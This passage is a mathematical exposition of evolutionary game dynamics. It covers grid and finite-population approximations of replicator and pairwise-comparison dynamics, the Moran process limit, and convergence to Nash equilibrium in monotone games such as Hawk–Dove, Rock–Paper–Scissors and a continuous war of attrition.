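We first change the payoffs from F_μ to F_ν while keeping the distribution of players fixed at μ. This changes the covariance by ∫ (g − ḡ_μ)(F_μ − F_ν) dμ. No payoff changes by more than d. The values of g differ by at most 1 across the interval, so their average absolute deviation from the mean is at most ½. This step therefore contributes at most d/2.

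Then change the players from μ to ν and keep the payoffs F_ν. The covariance changes by

∫ (g − ḡ_μ)(F_ν − F̄_ν) d(μ − ν).

The two averages can come from different populations because g − ḡ_μ averages to zero under μ and F_ν − F̄_ν averages to zero under ν, so each part of the integral is the correct covariance. Both factors have absolute value at most 1 and Lipschitz constant at most 1, so their product has Lipschitz constant at most 2 and this step contributes at most 2d.

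Adding the two and applying Grönwall's inequality gives

d(t) ≤ d(0)e^(Ct), with C = 5/2.

For a uniform start and n midpoints, the error is at most 3.0/n at T = 1 and 37/n at T = 2.

The same argument works on any compact strategy set. Let K_F be the Lipschitz constant of payoffs in the population state, measured in d_BL, let L_F be their Lipschitz constant in the strategy, and let G be the largest gap between a payoff and the average. Then

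C = K_F + max{2G, G + 2L_F}.

The constant is larger than on [0, 1] because g may now vary by 2 instead of 1.

The replicator equation has no separate term for the reference measure. Ambrosio and colleagues show that the equation for finitely many strategies can be written as the equation for measures, applied to a discrete state. Imitators adopt only strategies that are in use at the start, so the grid population follows the same equation as the continuum population and differs only in its initial state. The approximation is accurate for a fixed time because solutions depend continuously on the initial state. The grid can be unevenly spaced, as long as the initial shares are right.

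The continuous Hawk–Dove game has an exact solution that can be compared with the grid approximation. Strategies differ in payoff only through the term s(1 − 2m), where m is the average strategy, so a population with initial density proportional to e^(4s) always has a density proportional to e^(θs), where θ starts at 4 and changes at rate 1 − 2m. The shares on the midpoint grid are likewise proportional to e^(θs_i), and their θ also starts at 4. For equal θ, the two averages differ by about θ/(12n²). In both populations the average starts near 0.77 and falls towards ½ as the distribution becomes uniform. The distance between the two distributions stays close to 1/(4n) at all times, although the bound on it grows without limit over time.

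### Approximating the payoffs instead

The first results of this kind are in the 2002 paper by Oechssler and Riedel, who studied the replicator dynamic on a closed interval. Anderson cites its Theorem 4 for weak convergence over finite time and calls it a special case of his own theorem. That claim is correct only with an argument like the one above. According to Mendoza-Palacios and Hernández-Lerma, Oechssler and Riedel prove one statement about the original and discretised games starting from the same population, and a separate one about two populations following the same equation from different initial states.

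Mendoza-Palacios and Hernández-Lerma combine both changes in a single inequality and extend it to games between several populations with different strategy sets. They divide each strategy set into cells and replace the payoff function f by a step function f_ε, which treats all strategies in a cell as if they were one representative strategy. Suppose that f and f_ε never differ by more than ε and that |f| ≤ H. For two solutions μ and ν of the replicator dynamics with payoffs f and f_ε, they show that

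‖μ(t) − ν(t)‖_TV ≤ ‖μ(0) − ν(0)‖_TV e^(QT) + 2ε(e^(QT) − 1)/Q for all t ≤ T.

For a symmetric game Q = 5H, the Lipschitz constant already found for random matching.

A bound in total variation is possible because the population with step payoffs can remain spread over the whole continuum and start from the same state as the original. A population on grid points, by contrast, is always at distance 2 from one with a density. With step payoffs, all strategies in a cell earn the same, so their relative shares never change, and the total shares of the n cells follow n ordinary differential equations. Multiplying the initial density in each cell by the ratio of the cell's current share to its initial share gives the full distribution.

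If [0, 1] is divided into n cells represented by their midpoints, and f satisfies the same assumptions as before, then ε is at most 1/n and the total variation error at T = 1 is at most 59/n. The error in the share of any set of strategies is at most half of this, so with 1,000 cells it is at most 3 percentage points. A bound in d_BL does not give this guarantee for, say, the share above a price threshold.

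Their second theorem uses the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric (the Wasserstein distance W₁) and allows initial states that are close only in the weak sense. It requires Lipschitz payoffs, and for symmetric games Q = 2H + 3CH_L, where C is now the diameter of the strategy set and H_L is the Lipschitz constant of f. The last term has 2Cε in the proof but 2ε in the printed inequality. The two agree when the strategy set is [0, 1], because then C = 1.

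Mendoza-Palacios and Hernández-Lerma illustrate this theorem with the payoff −2x² − xy + 5x + y on [0, 2], where everybody plays 1 in equilibrium. They use 100 cells and a uniform start, and show the distribution at times 1,000 and 2,000. The theorem gives no useful guarantee at these times, since QT is already above 30,000 at t = 1,000. The distributions they show are still accurate, because the exact and grid populations are both concentrated around 1. The exact density is proportional to e^(−2t(x − 1)²), so its standard deviation at t = 1,000 is 0.016, which is less than the width of a cell.

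They also apply the total variation theorem to the war of attrition with a prize of 4 and a time limit of 10, because its payoffs are bounded, but boundedness is not enough to make the error small. In a cell on the diagonal, where both players choose nearly the same time, the payoff jumps by about 4 depending on who holds out longer. A step function takes a single value on that cell, so its maximum error there is at least about 2, however narrow the cell is. The theorem still applies, but its ε does not shrink as the grid gets finer.

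The approximation still converges in this game as the grid gets finer if the population starts with a bounded density. The large payoff error affects only meetings between two players in the same cell. Over a fixed period the density can grow by at most a fixed factor, so the share of the population in any one cell is of order 1/n, and so is the error in expected payoffs. The proof by Mendoza-Palacios and Hernández-Lerma works with this smaller error in place of ε. If a positive share of players initially chooses exactly the same time, the argument fails, and the approximation has to treat that time as a separate strategy.

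## Large populations with infinitely many strategies

A finite grid approximates the continuum of strategies but still assumes infinitely many players. Now let N players each choose a point from the continuum, as when N sellers each set a price. If player i uses strategy s_i, the population state is the empirical measure

μ^N = (1/N) Σ_i δ_(s_i),

where δ_s is a point mass at s. As with grids, we measure distances in the bounded-Lipschitz metric d_BL rather than in total variation.

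The solution μ(t) of the mean dynamic differs from μ^N(t) because the players' first strategies are only a sample from μ(0) and because every later switch depends on chance.

### The initial sample

Suppose that players draw their first strategies independently from μ(0). Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bound the average distance between such a sample and the distribution it comes from. If strategies lie in a bounded region of d-dimensional space, the average W₁ distance is at most a constant times

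- N^(−1/2) if d = 1,
- N^(−1/2) log(1 + N) if d = 2,
- N^(−1/d) if d is 3 or more.

Halving this bound takes four times as many players in one dimension and 1,024 times as many in ten.

The proof compares the sample with μ(0) on cubes of many sizes. There are about 2^(dℓ) cubes with sides of length 2^(−ℓ), and the errors in their shares add up to about √(2^(dℓ)/N). Correcting these errors means moving players a distance of about 2^(−ℓ), which contributes about 2^((d/2 − 1)ℓ)/√N to the estimate. In one dimension, the large cubes contribute most. In two dimensions, all sizes contribute equally, which produces the logarithm. In three or more dimensions, the smallest cubes contribute most, down to the size at which a cube holds about one player.

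Fournier and Guillin also show that these rates are close to the best possible. For example, if μ(0) is uniform on a cube, we can divide the cube into N small ones, and a sample of N players leaves many of them empty. A smooth μ(0) does not guarantee a better rate than N^(−1/2). If the distribution consists of two separate clusters, the number of players in each varies by chance, and correcting this means moving players between clusters. For strategy sets outside Euclidean space, *On the mean speed of convergence of empirical and occupation measures* (2011) gives bounds in complete, separable metric spaces.

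This sampling error grows by at most a factor of e^(KT) up to time T, by the stability estimate for d_BL. The solution that starts at the sample therefore stays close to μ(t) up to time T if N is large.

### Noise from later switches

The N players do not follow this solution exactly, however, and the stability estimate applies only to solutions. For example, if all strategies always earn the same, every state is a rest point under imitation, but the population still changes when each player copies a randomly chosen player at rate 1. If σ² is the variance of strategies in the population, the initial sample gives the average strategy a variance of σ²/N, and copying adds about 2σ²/N per unit of time. After half a time unit, copying has added as much variance as the initial sample did, and eventually everybody uses the same strategy.

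We can bound this noise by separating expected from random movement, as with finitely many strategies. The new difficulty is that d_BL involves infinitely many test functions, so the noise must be small for all of them at once. On [0, 1] there is a simple way to do this, because d_BL is equal to the area between the two distribution functions:

d_BL(μ, ν) = ∫₀¹ |μ([0, x]) − ν([0, x])| dx.

It is therefore enough to bound the noise in the share of players at or below each x.

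Take Smith's rule with uniform λ in the games used for the grid bounds, where a switch over a distance r happens at a rate of at most r. No player's total switch rate then exceeds 1/2. Each switch changes the share at or below x by at most 1/N. The variance of the noise in this share at time T is therefore at most

(NT/2) · (1/N²) = T/(2N).

By the mean-square form of Doob's inequality, the largest noise up to time T is on average at most twice the standard deviation, or √(2T/N). Integrating over x gives the same bound for d_BL. For these games, the right-hand side of the mean dynamic changes by at most 2D when the state changes by D. If D(t) is the distance between μ^N(t) and μ(t), Grönwall's inequality gives

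E[max D] ≤ (E[D(0)] + √(2T/N)) e^(2T),

where the maximum is over all times up to T.

If the players start with independent draws from the uniform distribution, E[D(0)] is about 0.31/√N and the bound at T = 1 is 12.8/√N, more than four-fifths of which comes from switching. About 16,000 players are enough for an average error of at most 0.1, and about 1.6 million for at most 0.01.

The same argument works for other pairwise-comparison protocols that satisfy Anderson's conditions, with constants that depend on the protocol. In higher dimensions, one compares shares on cubes of many sizes instead of distribution functions. This requires only the variance of the noise in each cube, so the switching error depends on N and d in the same way as the sampling error.

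### Players with a position and a mixed strategy

Ambrosio and colleagues study a model without switching noise. Each player has a position x in d-dimensional space and a mixed strategy σ, a probability distribution over a compact set U of actions. The player moves at the average velocity of these actions:

ẋ = ∫ e(x, u) dσ(u).

For example, if the two actions are to move left or right at speed 1, a player who chooses right with probability 0.7 moves right at speed 0.4. Each player's probabilities follow a separate replicator equation, in which an action becomes more likely if it earns more against the population than the player's current mixture does. The payoff J(x, u, x′, u′) of an action may depend on both players' positions and actions.

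For any N, these are ordinary differential equations with no randomness. The empirical measure of the N pairs (x, σ) solves the same equation as the infinite population, so here the stability estimate is enough. Ambrosio and colleagues define the distance between two players as the distance between their positions plus the bounded-Lipschitz distance between their mixed strategies, and compare populations in the corresponding W₁ metric. If J and e are Lipschitz and players' average distance from the origin is finite at the start, there is a unique solution from each initial distribution, and two solutions Σ and Σ′ satisfy

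W₁(Σ(t), Σ′(t)) ≤ e^(2Lt) W₁(Σ(0), Σ′(0)),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the interaction between two players. If the initial empirical measures converge in W₁ as N grows, the later ones also converge, uniformly over any fixed time span. Independent initial draws converge in this sense with probability one.

The rate depends on the dimension of a player's state. With m actions, a mixed strategy has m − 1 free probabilities, so the state has d + m − 1 dimensions. Players who move in a bounded part of a plane (d = 2) and choose between two actions (m = 2) have three-dimensional states, so the sampling error is of order N^(−1/3).

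The Lipschitz condition on J is fairly restrictive. Since U is compact, the condition bounds the difference between the payoffs of two actions at the same position, however far away the other players are. It therefore rules out a reward for moving towards others that grows in proportion to their distance.

Almi, Morandotti and Solombrino (2020), in *An alternate Lagrangian scheme for spatially inhomogeneous evolutionary games*, turn the model into a numerical method. In each time step, players first update their mixed strategies and then use the new ones to move. The method converges as the time step shrinks if all players start in a bounded region. It also covers other rules for updating mixed strategies, such as Markov chains.

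*Non-exchangeable evolutionary and mean field games and their applications* (Yoshioka, Tsujimura and Tanaka, 2025) gives each player a permanent type between 0 and 1 that affects payoffs. Players imitate only others of exactly the same type. The resulting replicator dynamic has a unique solution if payoffs are bounded, continuous in strategy and type, and Lipschitz in the population state. But if a finite number of players draw their types independently from a continuous distribution, no two have the same type, so nobody has anyone to imitate. A version with N players would have to group similar types together and let the number of players in each group grow as the groups become narrower.

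### The Moran process

The Moran process is a standard model of natural selection in a finite population. In each step of length τ, one player reproduces, and the offspring replaces a player chosen uniformly at random. The probability of reproducing is proportional to fitness, which for strategy s is

1 − w + wF(s).

The selection strength w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0, payoffs have no effect.

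Consider the population average of a test function g. When w is small, its expected change in one step is about (w/N) Cov(g, F), where Cov(g, F) is the covariance between g and payoffs among the players. The mean square of the change is about 2 Var(g)/N². There are 1/τ steps per unit of time, so

expected change per unit of time ≈ w/(τN) · Cov(g, F),
variance per unit of time ≈ 1/(τN²) · 2 Var(g).

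The covariance is the rate at which the replicator dynamic changes the average of g. The second line describes genetic drift, meaning random change from sampling, not the expected movement that probability theorists call drift.

In their 2026 paper on the Moran process, Almi and colleagues let N grow while τ and w tend to zero. They assume that the strategy set is a compact metric space and that payoffs are continuous in the strategy and the population state. The limit depends on the coefficients w/(τN) for selection and 1/(τN²) for genetic drift. All the examples in the table have τ = 10⁻⁶.

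| Selection coefficient | Genetic drift coefficient | Limit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | tends to 0 | replicator dynamic | N = 10,000, w = 10⁻²: coefficients 1 and 0.01 |
| positive | positive | replicator dynamic with Fleming–Viot diffusion | N = 1,000, w = 10⁻³: coefficients 1 and 1 |
| tends to 0 | positive | pure genetic drift | N = 1,000, w = 10⁻⁵: coefficients 0.01 and 1 |

Fleming–Viot diffusion is the continuous random motion that remains when individual replacements have effects too small to see separately. With two strategies, the equation in the second row becomes the Kimura equation of population genetics.

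Genetic drift can outweigh selection even when their coefficients are equal, as in the second example, where there are a million steps per unit of time. If the game is Hawk–Dove and 20 per cent of players are Hawks, selection raises this share by about 0.01 in a tenth of a time unit, while the standard deviation of the random change is about 0.18. Selection also hardly delays the loss of a strategy. From equal shares, one strategy dies out after about 0.75 time units on average, compared with 0.69 without selection, although the replicator equation alone would keep the shares equal forever. In the first example, the loss takes more than 20 billion time units on average. The ratio of the selection coefficient to the genetic drift coefficient is Nw, which is 100 in the first example and 1 in the second.

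Genetic drift also removes strategies quickly when there are many of them. Suppose that 1,000 players start with 1,000 different strategies, that w = 0 and that τ = 10⁻⁶. Going back in time, any two players' strategies merge into a single source at rate 2/(τN²) = 2, so about ten strategies remain after 0.1 time units, and it takes 0.999 time units on average until only one is left. The Moran process never creates new strategies, so N players never use more than N of them, but Almi and colleagues point out that the number can still grow without limit as N does.

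### A distribution over population states

When genetic drift remains in the limit, the initial state no longer determines later ones. Almi and colleagues therefore describe the population by a probability distribution Λ_t over population states. With two strategies, a state is a number x between 0 and 1, and Λ_t is the distribution of x at time t. With a continuum of strategies, each state is itself a probability measure, so Λ_t is a probability measure on a set of probability measures.

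The equation for Λ_t has a replicator term, which moves each possible state along the replicator dynamic, and a Fleming–Viot diffusion term, which spreads probability over different states. The diffusion term disappears if the genetic drift coefficient tends to zero. If payoffs are also Lipschitz in the strategy and the population state, each initial state has only one replicator solution, and Λ_t carries the state along it.

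If the population's initial state is known, Λ_t is then concentrated on a single state. The W₁ distance between the distribution of the N-player process and this limit is the average distance between the random population state and the replicator solution. This distance tends to zero at every fixed time, so the theorem gives a deterministic approximation, but no convergence rate. If payoffs are only continuous, Λ_t may be spread over several solutions from the same initial state, and the theorem guarantees convergence only along suitable sequences of population sizes.

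Morandotti and Orlando (2025), in *Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process*, had already proved the replicator limit for finitely many strategies. They let N grow like τ^(−α) and w shrink like τ^β, and require α + β = 1 and α > 1/2. For example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, a time step of 10⁻¹⁰ gives a million players and w = 10⁻⁴, so the selection coefficient is 1 and the genetic drift coefficient is 0.01. If α + β is greater than 1, selection is too weak to change the state on this time scale. If the sum is less than 1, the model requires a different time scale. At α = 1/2, genetic drift no longer vanishes. The later work covers this case and infinite strategy sets.

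One condition of Kurtz's theorem fails in this limit because the total jump distance per unit of time does not stay bounded. Each player is replaced about 1/(τN) times per unit of time, which grows like 1/w as w tends to zero. The replicator limit still holds because most of these changes cancel, and the remaining variance is of order 1/(τN²), which tends to zero.

### Strong selection

If w stays fixed, Almi and colleagues choose the time step so that 1/(τN) tends to a positive number γ. The genetic drift coefficient is then about γ/N and vanishes automatically. The limit is deterministic, but the growth rate of a strategy changes to

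γw(F − F̄)/(1 + w(F̄ − 1)).

The denominator is the population's average fitness. With w = 1 and γ = 1, the growth rate is (F − F̄)/F̄, so it now depends on the level of payoffs.

Payoffs must be positive when w = 1, so we must add a constant to the Hawk–Dove payoffs. If we add 2, the share of Hawks at x = 0.2 grows at rate 0.096/2.92 = 0.033. If we add 10, it grows at rate 0.0088. The replicator equation gives 0.096 in both cases. The denominator is the same for all strategies, so it changes how fast the population moves but not its path.

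### Which strategy takes over

Without mutation, all members of a finite population in the Moran process eventually use the same strategy. Chalub and Souza (2026), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, ask when this outcome matches the replicator equation for two strategies. When the equation has a stable mixed equilibrium, they require each strategy to keep a positive probability of taking over as Nw grows.

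Hawk–Dove with an equilibrium at 1/2 passes this test, since each strategy takes over about half the time. But if the resource is worth 1.6 instead of 2, the equilibrium moves to 40 per cent Hawks. With N = 10,000 and w = 0.01, the probability that Hawks take over from there is a few in a billion, and tends to zero as Nw grows. Chalub and Souza show that two-player Hawk–Dove games with an equilibrium other than 1/2 always fail the test, and that matching such an equilibrium may require interactions among many players.

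The population can stay near the equilibrium for a long time even when this test is not passed. In the example with 40 per cent Hawks and τ = 10⁻⁶, it stays there for about eight million time units on average before one strategy takes over. The replicator equation describes this long period well but does not predict that the Doves will almost certainly take over.

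## Testing whether play converges to Nash equilibrium

Under pairwise comparison, every rest point is a Nash equilibrium, but the population may never reach one. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, it cycles forever if losing subtracts more from a player's payoff than winning adds. The population does converge if the game is monotone and the protocol is impartial, and a modeller can check these two properties separately.

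### Monotone games

Write ⟨g, μ⟩ for the integral ∫ g dμ. A game is monotone if every two population states μ and ν satisfy

⟨F(μ) − F(ν), μ − ν⟩ ≤ 0,

and strictly monotone if the inequality is strict whenever μ ≠ ν. With finitely many strategies, the left-hand side is Σ_i (F_i(x) − F_i(y))(x_i − y_i). The condition means that when the population moves from one state to another, the strategies that gain players do not, on balance, gain payoff relative to those that lose players.

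In Hawk–Dove, let x and y be two shares of Hawks. The share of Doves changes by the opposite amount, so the sum is x − y times the change in the payoff gap 1 − 2x:

(x − y)((1 − 2x) − (1 − 2y)) = −2(x − y)².

The game is strictly monotone. The continuous version is monotone but not strictly so. Its result is −2(m − m′)², where m and m′ are the average strategies in the two populations, and this is zero when different distributions have the same average. The two-strategy coordination game is not monotone, because its result is +2(x − y)².

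For Rock–Paper–Scissors with a payoff of w for a win and −l for a loss, the sum is −½(w − l) Σ_i (x_i − y_i)². The game is strictly monotone if w > l, and it fails the test if w < l. In the standard game, where w = l, the sum is always zero.

*Stable Games and their Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2009) gives many other examples of monotone games, including symmetric zero-sum games and congestion games in which delays rise with traffic. Hawk–Dove is no longer monotone if players only meet members of a second population. If the Hawk shares in the two populations change by Δp and Δq, the sum is −4ΔpΔq, which is positive when one share rises and the other falls. This fits the unequal equilibrium in the two-population laboratory experiment.

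Monotonicity has a useful consequence for any Nash equilibrium x*. The definition gives Σ_i (x_i − x*_i)(F_i(x) − F_i(x*)) ≤ 0, and the equilibrium condition gives Σ_i (x_i − x*_i)F_i(x*) ≤ 0. Adding the two yields

Σ_i (x_i − x*_i)F_i(x) ≤ 0 at every state x.

A player who mixes strategies in the proportions x* therefore always earns at least the population average. A strictly monotone game has only one Nash equilibrium.

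Nash stationarity and positive correlation (a tendency for players to move towards better strategies) do not guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sandholm show this with a rule for standard Rock–Paper–Scissors. Players switch to strategies that earn more than the population average, but they almost ignore such a strategy if the one it beats is also doing well. The rule satisfies both conditions, yet from many starting points the population ends up in a cycle.

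### A function that falls along solutions

To prove convergence, one looks for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the Nash equilibria, positive everywhere else, and falls whenever the population is not at equilibrium. For an impartial pairwise-comparison protocol, Hofbauer and Sandholm construct it in two steps. First, they integrate the switch rate over payoff gains:

ψ_j(d) = ∫₀ᵈ φ_j(a) da for d > 0, and ψ_j(d) = 0 otherwise.

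Then they add up the results over all candidate strategies and average over the players' current strategies:

Ψ(x) = Σ_i x_i g_i, where g_i = Σ_k ψ_k(F_k − F_i).

Ψ is zero only if no player could gain by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Under Smith's rule ψ_j(d) = d²/2, so in Hawk–Dove

Ψ = (1 − x)(1 − 2x)²/2 for x ≤ 1/2.

Ψ is 0.5 when there are no Hawks, 0.144 at x = 0.2 and 0.012 at x = 0.4. Above x = 1/2, Ψ = x(2x − 1)²/2. If players draw candidates with equal probability, all values are half as large.

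Ψ changes over time for two reasons. One is that payoffs change. Since the derivative of ψ_j is the switch rate φ_j, this contributes

Σ_i Σ_j x_i φ_ij(Ḟ_j − Ḟ_i) = Σ_j ẋ_j Ḟ_j.

In a monotone game with differentiable payoffs, this is never positive, which follows from applying the definition of monotonicity to the states at two nearby times.

The other reason is that players move. Each switch from i to j replaces g_i by g_j, which contributes

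Σ_i Σ_j x_i φ_ij(g_j − g_i).

Players switch from i to j only if j has a higher payoff than i. Any third strategy k then offers a smaller gain to a j-player than to an i-player, and under an impartial protocol both apply the same function ψ_k to that gain. The terms of g_j are therefore no larger than those of g_i, and the term for j is positive in g_i but zero in g_j, so every switch lowers Ψ.

In Hawk–Dove with x below 1/2, changes in payoffs contribute −2ẋ² and players switching strategies contribute −(1 − x)(1 − 2x)³/2. At x = 0, these terms equal −2 and −0.5.

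Impartiality matters for the second contribution. Suppose three strategies currently earn 0, 1 and 2. Under Smith's rule, their g values are 2.5, 0.5 and 0, so every switch takes a player to a strategy with a lower g. If players of the middle strategy revise ten times as often as the others, that strategy's g rises to 5, and a player who moves from the worst strategy to the middle one raises Ψ. Hofbauer and Sandholm explain that without impartiality, a good strategy may lose its players faster than a bad one.

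Convergence to equilibrium also eliminates strictly dominated strategies. If we add a copy of Scissors to standard Rock–Paper–Scissors and lower its payoff by a constant d, the game is still monotone because the constant cancels in F(μ) − F(ν). In this game, the share of players using the inferior copy goes to zero under Smith's rule.

Kara and Martins note that if all solutions of the mean dynamic approach a stable set of equilibria, the stationary distributions of the finite-population process concentrate near that set as the number of players grows.

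Play may still converge in a game that fails the monotonicity test. In potential games, payoffs are the gradient of a single function of the population state, and positive correlation makes this function rise until the population comes to rest. Every two-strategy game, including the coordination game, is a potential game. In other games, Sandholm's result on regular evolutionarily stable states may establish local stability.

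### Rock–Paper–Scissors under the two dynamics

The replicator dynamic can cycle even in a monotone game. A strategy's percentage growth rate is F_i − F̄, so in Rock–Paper–Scissors

d/dt ln(x_R x_P x_S) = F_R + F_P + F_S − 3F̄ = (3/2)(w − l) Σ_i (x_i − 1/3)².

In the standard game the right-hand side is zero, so the product of the three shares never changes. A population that starts with 60 per cent Rock, 30 per cent Paper and 10 per cent Scissors stays on the closed curve where the product is 0.018. It never reaches equal shares, where the product is 1/27, or about 0.037. Near equal shares, one cycle takes about 10.9 time units.

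Mabrok (2018), in *Passivity Analysis of Replicator Dynamics and its Variations*, describes the general pattern in terms of control theory. For an equilibrium x*, he uses the relative entropy

H = Σ_i x*_i ln(x*_i/x_i),

which measures how far the population is from x*. Under the replicator dynamic its rate of change is exactly Σ_i (x_i − x*_i)F_i(x). Mabrok calls the dynamic lossless because this is an equality, with no extra term that reduces H. Any fall in H must come from the game. In a strictly monotone game the rate is negative away from equilibrium, so a population that starts with every strategy in use converges. In the standard game it is zero.

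Smith's rule has the term that the replicator dynamic lacks. In the standard game, changing payoffs contribute nothing to the change in Ψ, but players switching strategies still lower it. At the state with shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, Ψ is 0.18 and falls at a rate of 0.13.

Convergence is slow, however. Near equal shares, the population mostly rotates around the equilibrium. Averaged over one rotation, its distance r from equilibrium shrinks at rate 1.56r², so the distance eventually falls like 0.64/t. Coming within 0.01 of equal shares takes about 64 time units, and coming within 0.001 takes about 640.

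The table gives the outcome when all three strategies are in use at the start and the shares are unequal.

| Payoffs | Replicator | Smith's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A win earns more than a loss costs | converges | converges |
| Equal | cycles on a closed curve | converges slowly |
| A loss costs more than a win earns | approaches the edge of the triangle | settles into a cycle |

### Separate tests for the protocol and the game

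For a continuum of strategies, sums over strategies become integrals:

Ψ(μ) = ∫∫ ψ_s′(F_μ(s′) − F_μ(s)) dλ(s′) dμ(s).

In 2014, Cheung proved that the set of Nash equilibria is globally asymptotically stable under impartial pairwise-comparison dynamics in monotone games with a continuous strategy set. In the weak topology, populations approach this set from every starting point, and those that start close to it stay close.

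Anderson and colleagues recover this result from a more general theory. They treat the revision protocol as a system that receives a payoff function ρ and moves the population, so that μ̇ = v(μ, ρ). The game closes the loop by setting ρ = F(μ). The protocol is δ-dissipative with supply rate w if there are two non-negative functions, a storage function Σ(μ, ρ) and a dissipation term σ(μ, ρ), such that

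rate of change of Σ ≤ −σ(μ, ρ) + w(μ̇, ρ̇)

for every possible change ρ̇ in payoffs. Σ must be zero exactly where the population is at rest. The protocol is strictly δ-dissipative if σ is also zero only there and Σ has suitably continuous derivatives.

The most important case is the supply rate w(μ̇, ρ̇) = ⟨ρ̇, μ̇⟩, for which the protocol is called δ-passive. Impartial pairwise comparison is strictly δ-passive, with Ψ as the storage function and the loss from players' moves as σ. In the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, players switch to a candidate strategy at a rate equal to the excess of its payoff over the population average. This dynamic is also strictly δ-passive, with storage function ½ ∫ [F_μ(s) − F̄_μ]²_+ dλ(s).

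The game satisfies the condition required of it if the supply rate is never positive when payoffs change according to the game. For a δ-passive protocol, this condition is monotonicity. One proof of δ-passivity therefore covers every monotone game that meets the continuity conditions, so a modeller can switch between these games without finding a new Lyapunov function.

Anderson and colleagues assume a compact strategy set, a unique solution from each initial state and Nash stationarity. For their two example dynamics, the reference measure must also give positive weight to every region of the strategy set. The continuity conditions for a monotone game are as follows:

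1. The payoff F_μ(s) is continuous in the strategy s.
2. F is weakly continuous, so a small change of the population in the weak sense changes all payoffs only slightly.
3. F extends to a continuously differentiable function on an open set of signed measures around the population states, and the extension is weakly continuous too.
4. The derivative of F is weakly continuous, both in the population state and as a linear map.
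5. The velocity v is bounded on compact sets of states and payoffs, and it varies weakly continuously with both.

If the protocol is δ-passive, the first three conditions guarantee that populations starting near the equilibria stay near them. Convergence from every starting point requires all five conditions and strict δ-passivity.

The fourth condition is too strong if read literally. A linear payoff map that is continuous from the full weak topology to the sup norm can depend on only finitely many averages of the population. Continuous Hawk–Dove meets this condition because its payoffs depend only on the average strategy, but most games with a continuum of strategies do not. The proof uses only weakly convergent sequences of states, so continuity along such sequences is enough. Games with random matching have this property if the payoff f(s, s′) is continuous in both strategies.

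### The continuous war of attrition

The original war of attrition fails these conditions because its payoffs jump. Anderson and colleagues propose a continuous version in which a player who is willing to wait until time s earns

f(s, s′) = VΘ(s − s′) − min{s, s′}

against an opponent who is willing to wait until s′. As in the original, both pay until the first one leaves. Θ is the share of the prize V that goes to the s-player. It is Lipschitz, lies between 0 and 1 and satisfies Θ(a) + Θ(−a) = 1, so the two shares always add up to the whole prize. For example, the share might rise in a straight line from 0 for a player who leaves a second earlier to 1 for one who stays a second longer.

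To check monotonicity, take two populations μ and ν and let κ = μ − ν, which has total mass zero. The prize contributes V ∬ Θ(s − s′) dκ(s′) dκ(s). Swapping s and s′ does not change the integral, and the original and swapped forms add up to V ∬ 1 dκ dκ = 0, so the prize contributes nothing.

For the cost, write min{s, s′} as the length of time during which both players are still waiting. If the time limit is T, this gives

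⟨F(μ) − F(ν), μ − ν⟩ = −∫₀ᵀ (μ([t, T]) − ν([t, T]))² dt,

where μ([t, T]) is the share of players prepared to wait at least until t. If everybody waits until 1 in one population and until 1.5 in the other, the result is −0.5. It is zero only if the populations are identical, so the game is strictly monotone and has exactly one equilibrium.

Only the prize term needed smoothing, because the cost min{s, s′} was already continuous. An earlier version by Iyer and Killingback also smoothed the cost, and it is unclear whether that game is monotone.

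Under both impartial pairwise comparison and the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, the population converges weakly to the equilibrium from every starting point. Anderson and colleagues also simulated the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic with T = 2, V = 1 and a steep S-shaped Θ. The population approached a distribution close to the equilibrium of the original game from both a uniform and a bell-shaped initial distribution.

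### Delayed payoffs

The convergence proof assumes that players respond to current payoffs. Suppose instead that they respond to a smoothed payoff ρ, which follows

ρ̇ = a(F(μ) − ρ).

The smoothed payoff is a running average of past payoffs in which the average age of the information is 1/a. Smoothing doesn't change the rest points, but it may make them unstable. When Anderson and colleagues added smoothing with a = 1 to their simulation of the continuous war of attrition, the population kept oscillating beyond t = 10⁴.

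A calculation for Smith's rule near equilibrium helps to explain this. In Hawk–Dove, let y = x − 1/2 be the deviation in the share of Hawks and p the smoothed payoff gap. For small deviations,

ẏ = p/2 and ṗ = a(−2y − p).

Solutions behave like e^(rt), where r² + ar + a = 0. Both roots have negative real parts for every a > 0. With a = 1, the population overshoots, but its deviations shrink like e^(−t/2).

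In standard Rock–Paper–Scissors, the corresponding equation is r² + ar = ±i√3·a, which has a root with positive real part for every a > 0. Even slight smoothing therefore prevents convergence in this game, because by the time players respond to the success of Rock, many others have already moved to Paper. With a = 1, deviations from equal shares grow like e^(t/2). With a = 100, they grow at first by about 3 per cent per time unit, and by a rough calculation the population then circles equal shares at a distance of about 0.02.

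If a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts, the equilibrium stays locally stable as long as the parameter *a* is large enough. The prize in the continuous war of attrition, like standard Rock–Paper–Scissors, contributes zero to the monotonicity test. This is a likely reason for the oscillations.

Anderson and colleagues extend their theorem to payoffs with their own dynamics. The extension requires the payoff process to have a storage function whose changes offset the energy supplied to the population. They also simulate a monotone game with f(s, s′) = cos(2πs) − cos(2πs′), in which play converges despite smoothing. This is an easy case because the payoff difference between any two strategies does not depend on what others do, so smoothing can only delay the players' response.

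### Revision rates that depend on the strategy

The firms that reconsider a supplier only when a part fails have switch rate r_i φ_j(F_j − F_i). This includes the failure rate r_i, so the convergence proof for impartial protocols does not cover them. Kara and Martins adapt the Lyapunov function by multiplying each g_i by r_i. With two strategies, the protocol is δ-passive for any rates. With three or more, they prove δ-passivity if the ratio R of the highest rate to the lowest is below a bound that depends on the protocol and the number of strategies.

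The bound allows some switches to raise Ψ, as long as others lower it by more. Suppose three strategies earn 0, 0.25 and 1, and firms use Smith's rule but revise at different rates. Before weighting, g is 0.531, 0.281 and 0. If firms with the middle strategy revise ten times as often as the others, their weighted g is 2.81. Firms on the worst strategy switch to the middle one at rate 0.25, which contributes 0.25 × (2.81 − 0.53) = 0.57 per firm, and to the best one at rate 1, which contributes −0.53. The sum is slightly positive. It would be zero if the ratio of revision rates were about 9.4, which is also the bound for Smith's rule with three strategies.

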